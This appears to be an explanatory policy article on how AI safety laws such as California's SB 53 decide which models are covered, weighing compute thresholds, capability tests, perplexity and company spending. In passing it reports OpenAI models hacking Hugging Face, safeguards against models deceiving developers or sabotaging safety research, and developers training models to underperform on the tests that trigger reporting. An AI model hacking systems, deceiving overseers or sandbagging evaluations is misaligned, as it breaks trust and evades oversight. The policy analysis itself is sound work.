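California's review of its AI laws, which Newsom released on 18 November 2026, recommends changes beyond the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. The baseline standards would be the biggest change in scope, since SB 53 now covers only developers above the compute threshold. Hashim and colleagues reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

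OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law before its own models hacked Hugging Face.

### Too many models, or too few

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research institute, projects that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the 200 would be far from the frontier by then. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would subject relatively harmless models to unnecessary regulation.

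The burden would be smaller than one might expect from the number, because companies with several models could reuse much of their work and smaller developers would have to produce only the basic report. The projection is more worrying when combined with McCandlish's disclosure, because by 2030 SB 53 could require reports on dozens of unremarkable models while missing some of the strongest. Raising the compute threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

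When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because more of its models may fall between the two figures.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover start-ups. A rough calculation supports him as far as compute is concerned. Ten thousand chips can perform 10^25 operations in just under twelve days, which would cost about $7 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour. The true cost would be higher because chips spend part of their time idle or waiting for data, but a well-funded start-up could still afford it. By the same calculation, 10^26 operations would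 cost about $70 million, which far fewer start-ups could afford.

Whether the objection applies to Anthropic's proposal depends on how legislators write it. If they replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53's definition of a frontier model, start-ups above the new threshold would have to publish the basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but not assess catastrophic risks. If they applied the lower figure only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, and kept the $500 million revenue test, a start-up would have no new duties unless its revenue passed that amount or a large company took control of it.

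That protection for start-ups would leave a gap for well-funded companies that don't yet have much revenue. A developer could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and release it without a report, because SB 53 measures size by revenue, not spending.

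## Proposals to use capability or company tests

Compute thresholds have advantages, but they miss some capable models and cover some ordinary ones, so critics have proposed two replacements. One is to require a system card when tests show that a model has certain capabilities. The other is to cover every company that spends enough on AI development, whatever its models can do.

### The case for compute

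*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defends compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Developers know before training whether a law will apply. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could check the compute a developer reports against its bills. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford to cross it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimated the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at between $70 million and $290 million.

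Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. As developers use more compute, data and parameters, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, but its practical skills improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring creates the appearance of such jumps. If the jumps are real, they support using compute thresholds, which would cover a large model even if it had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

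The article recommends a compute threshold as a filter to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Newsom commissioned, likewise accepts compute as an easy initial screen but advises against using it alone.

A filter should probably have a low threshold, because a later test can exempt a harmless model that it catches, but nobody examines a dangerous model that it misses. The EU's rebuttal and designation procedures provide a second step. California's SB 53 has none, so the filter's result is final there.

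### Why training totals can mislead

The case against compute thresholds is that two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do, for at least three reasons.

The first is better algorithms. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the figure, would take about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026, or half the EU's threshold.

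Legislators could regularly lower the compute threshold, or define it in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. As the threshold falls, it also starts to cover small companies. Renting chips for 5 × 10^24 operations would cost about $3.5 million, half the cost of reaching the EU's threshold.

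Distillation causes a different problem because it can give a small model a large one's abilities. No good general figure exists for how much compute it saves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's small reasoning models, which probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. One of them, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. This shows how good small models can be, but not how much of their ability came from distillation.

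A law can explicitly cover distilled models. New York's RAISE Act originally did, but the March 2026 amendments removed the provision, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A provision like this would need to exempt weak models, such as those made for phones.

Finally, a model can become more capable during use, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training FLOP but may need only 10^24 if the model does more work during use. The hundredfold reduction is not a measurement. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has claimed that reasoning is like a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

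Developers have to train models to reason well, and both the EU and California count that training toward their thresholds. But Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that observers put all training after the initial run at 10% to 20% of the total, so counting it may barely change the figure. Lowering the threshold to add a safety margin would have a larger effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that improvements made after the initial training are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the compute. To catch models that could reach the level of a 10^26 model after such improvements, a law would need a threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The EU's threshold and the one Anthropic proposed for large developers are both in that range.

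These replies keep compute useful for choosing which models to test. But a threshold with enough margin for all three problems will cover many ordinary models, which makes compute a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

### How a capability trigger would work

A capability trigger needs a set of tests, someone to run them, a pass mark and a date. OpenAI's internal system shows what this involves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model released in February 2026, the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI uses that rating for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It looks for three skills, with one benchmark for each:

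- finding and exploiting security flaws, which it tests with professional-level hacking puzzles
- working consistently, which it tests with CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications
- carrying out a whole attack, which it tests on a simulated network

A model has to pass all three before OpenAI considers the rating. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, scoring 87% on CVE-Bench compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI's leaders also look at other evidence, but a law that relied on the score alone could make a company's duties depend on a difference this small.

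The result also depends on how hard the testers try. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. A shorter test would have made the model look weaker, so a law would have to specify the amount of testing as well as the threshold. It would also need a rule for counting refusals. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

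Whether a fixed pass mark goes out of date depends on the law's purpose. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, separated strong models from weak ones in 2020, when GPT-3 led with 43.9%. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical maximum, which is about 93% because some questions contain errors. A benchmark like this can no longer identify the most advanced models. But if a score reliably showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, that score would matter just as much after every model had reached it.

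The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to let CAISI define frontier models. After consulting companies, CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. That would be faster than waiting for California's legislature to amend a numerical threshold, but the proposal doesn't name any tests or say who would run them.

A law that uses capability tests has to avoid a circular rule. If only dangerous models need a report on their testing, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this gives a developer that wants to avoid reporting a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the tests that determine whether it needs a report.

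A law could require tests for every model above a low compute threshold and use the results to decide what the developer must publish. But testing is the expensive part, and the developer would already have paid for it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general costs much less when companies already have the information. Withholding the results of models that score below the cutoff would save little money, and it would keep the public from checking the developer's claim that a model was not dangerous.

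The timing of capability tests is less of a problem for system cards than for other rules. Developers run the tests after training, which is too late to trigger precautions during training but early enough to require a card at release. The tests' narrow coverage is a bigger limitation. A trigger based on catastrophic capabilities would probably not have required a card for GPT-4.1, because its known weaknesses were of other kinds.

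### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute was over what the model's High cybersecurity rating required, not whether it needed a card. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, when a model reaches that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

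OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

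Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the same safeguard came into question again in July, after the incident with OpenAI's rogue models.

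OpenAI treated two uncertain capabilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in hacking, but assumed that it did because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no robust evidence about autonomy, but concluded that the model lacked that capability. A law with a capability trigger would need to specify which assumption applies when tests are inconclusive. Otherwise the developer can choose the assumption, much as OpenAI chose what "frontier" meant for GPT-4.1.

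### Perplexity as a yardstick

A single number that every developer calculates in the same way might avoid such arguments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to use it to pace AI development, not to decide which models need system cards. Under his proposal, they would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behavior. But the same number could in principle determine which models need system cards, and the debate about it helps test that idea.

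Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. For each token, the model gives a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token), and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Unlike a compute total, perplexity improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. For this reason, a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called it "directionally much better than just compute", according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

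Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks, including that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

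Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. A developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. That makes perplexity less suitable than compute for a legal trigger, since a developer that cuts compute usually gives up some capability. Finally, he objects that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

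Don't Worry About the Vase points out that companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A regulator could partly fix this with a standard set of secret texts and a score per character, but the score would still not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, but each would need the kind of agreed tests that capability triggers lack.

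### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would test the company instead of measuring its models. In their example, a law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change much more slowly than the models do.

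Spending is a better measure of size than revenue for this purpose because it would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

A company trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found and how they tested for them. Between reports, the companies would disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

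That could bring the "not frontier" claim back in another form. OpenAI could have said that releasing GPT-4.1 was not a major decision of this kind and waited for the next regular report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's separate idea for model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, would work better for system cards. A covered company would need an up-to-date document for each model it offers to the public, but one document could cover several models. Under the same rule for system cards, OpenAI would have needed a card covering GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, regardless of their capabilities.

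The main objection to company tests is that they would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, and they advise against generic tests such as the number of employees. Such tests can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those companies but would still miss small developers like DeepSeek.

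Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks that need their own rules, but they concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Their reply justifies covering large companies, but not limiting coverage to them.

### Combining the triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from a law's purpose and choosing a threshold that fits it. If the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, tests of those capabilities fit best. If it is to protect the many people and businesses that depend on a model, the number of users may be a better guide. They then ask when a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. The main options compare roughly as follows:

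| Trigger | When the developer knows | Difficulty of measurement | What outsiders need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly standard methods, complicated by distillation and synthetic data | Records from the developer or its cloud provider |
| Capability tests | After training | No agreed tests or pass marks | Access to the model and the test |
| AI spending | When the company sets its budget | Needs rules on which spending counts | Detailed accounts |
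| Number of users | After release | Hard to count for models that anyone can download | Usage data |

No option does well on everything, so most serious proposals combine several. The way they combine them affects which models the law covers. SB 53 requires risk information only from developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid the requirement by staying below either one. A law that applied above either threshold would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue and large companies' efficient models, but it would also cover more harmless models.

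Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another hybrid, in which the law covers a whole company if any one of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP or has training compute costs of at least $100 million. This could close much of the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed without lowering the threshold, because one model above 10^26 FLOP would also bring the company's smaller models under the law. A company that kept every model just below the threshold would still not be covered.

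Capability tests could then serve as a backup for covering small developers' models. A regulator would test models that came to its attention and require a card for those with dangerous capabilities, much as the European Commission can designate models below its threshold. The card would often come after release, and the regulator would need enough staff to notice the right models. But not every small company would bear the burden of testing.

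Any of these designs can fail if companies alone decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that this can lead to widespread "null compliance", where companies conclude they have nothing to report. They also recommend letting policymakers replace a measure as well as change its value. That would have helped with compute, which looked like a much better guide to capability before reasoning models arrived.
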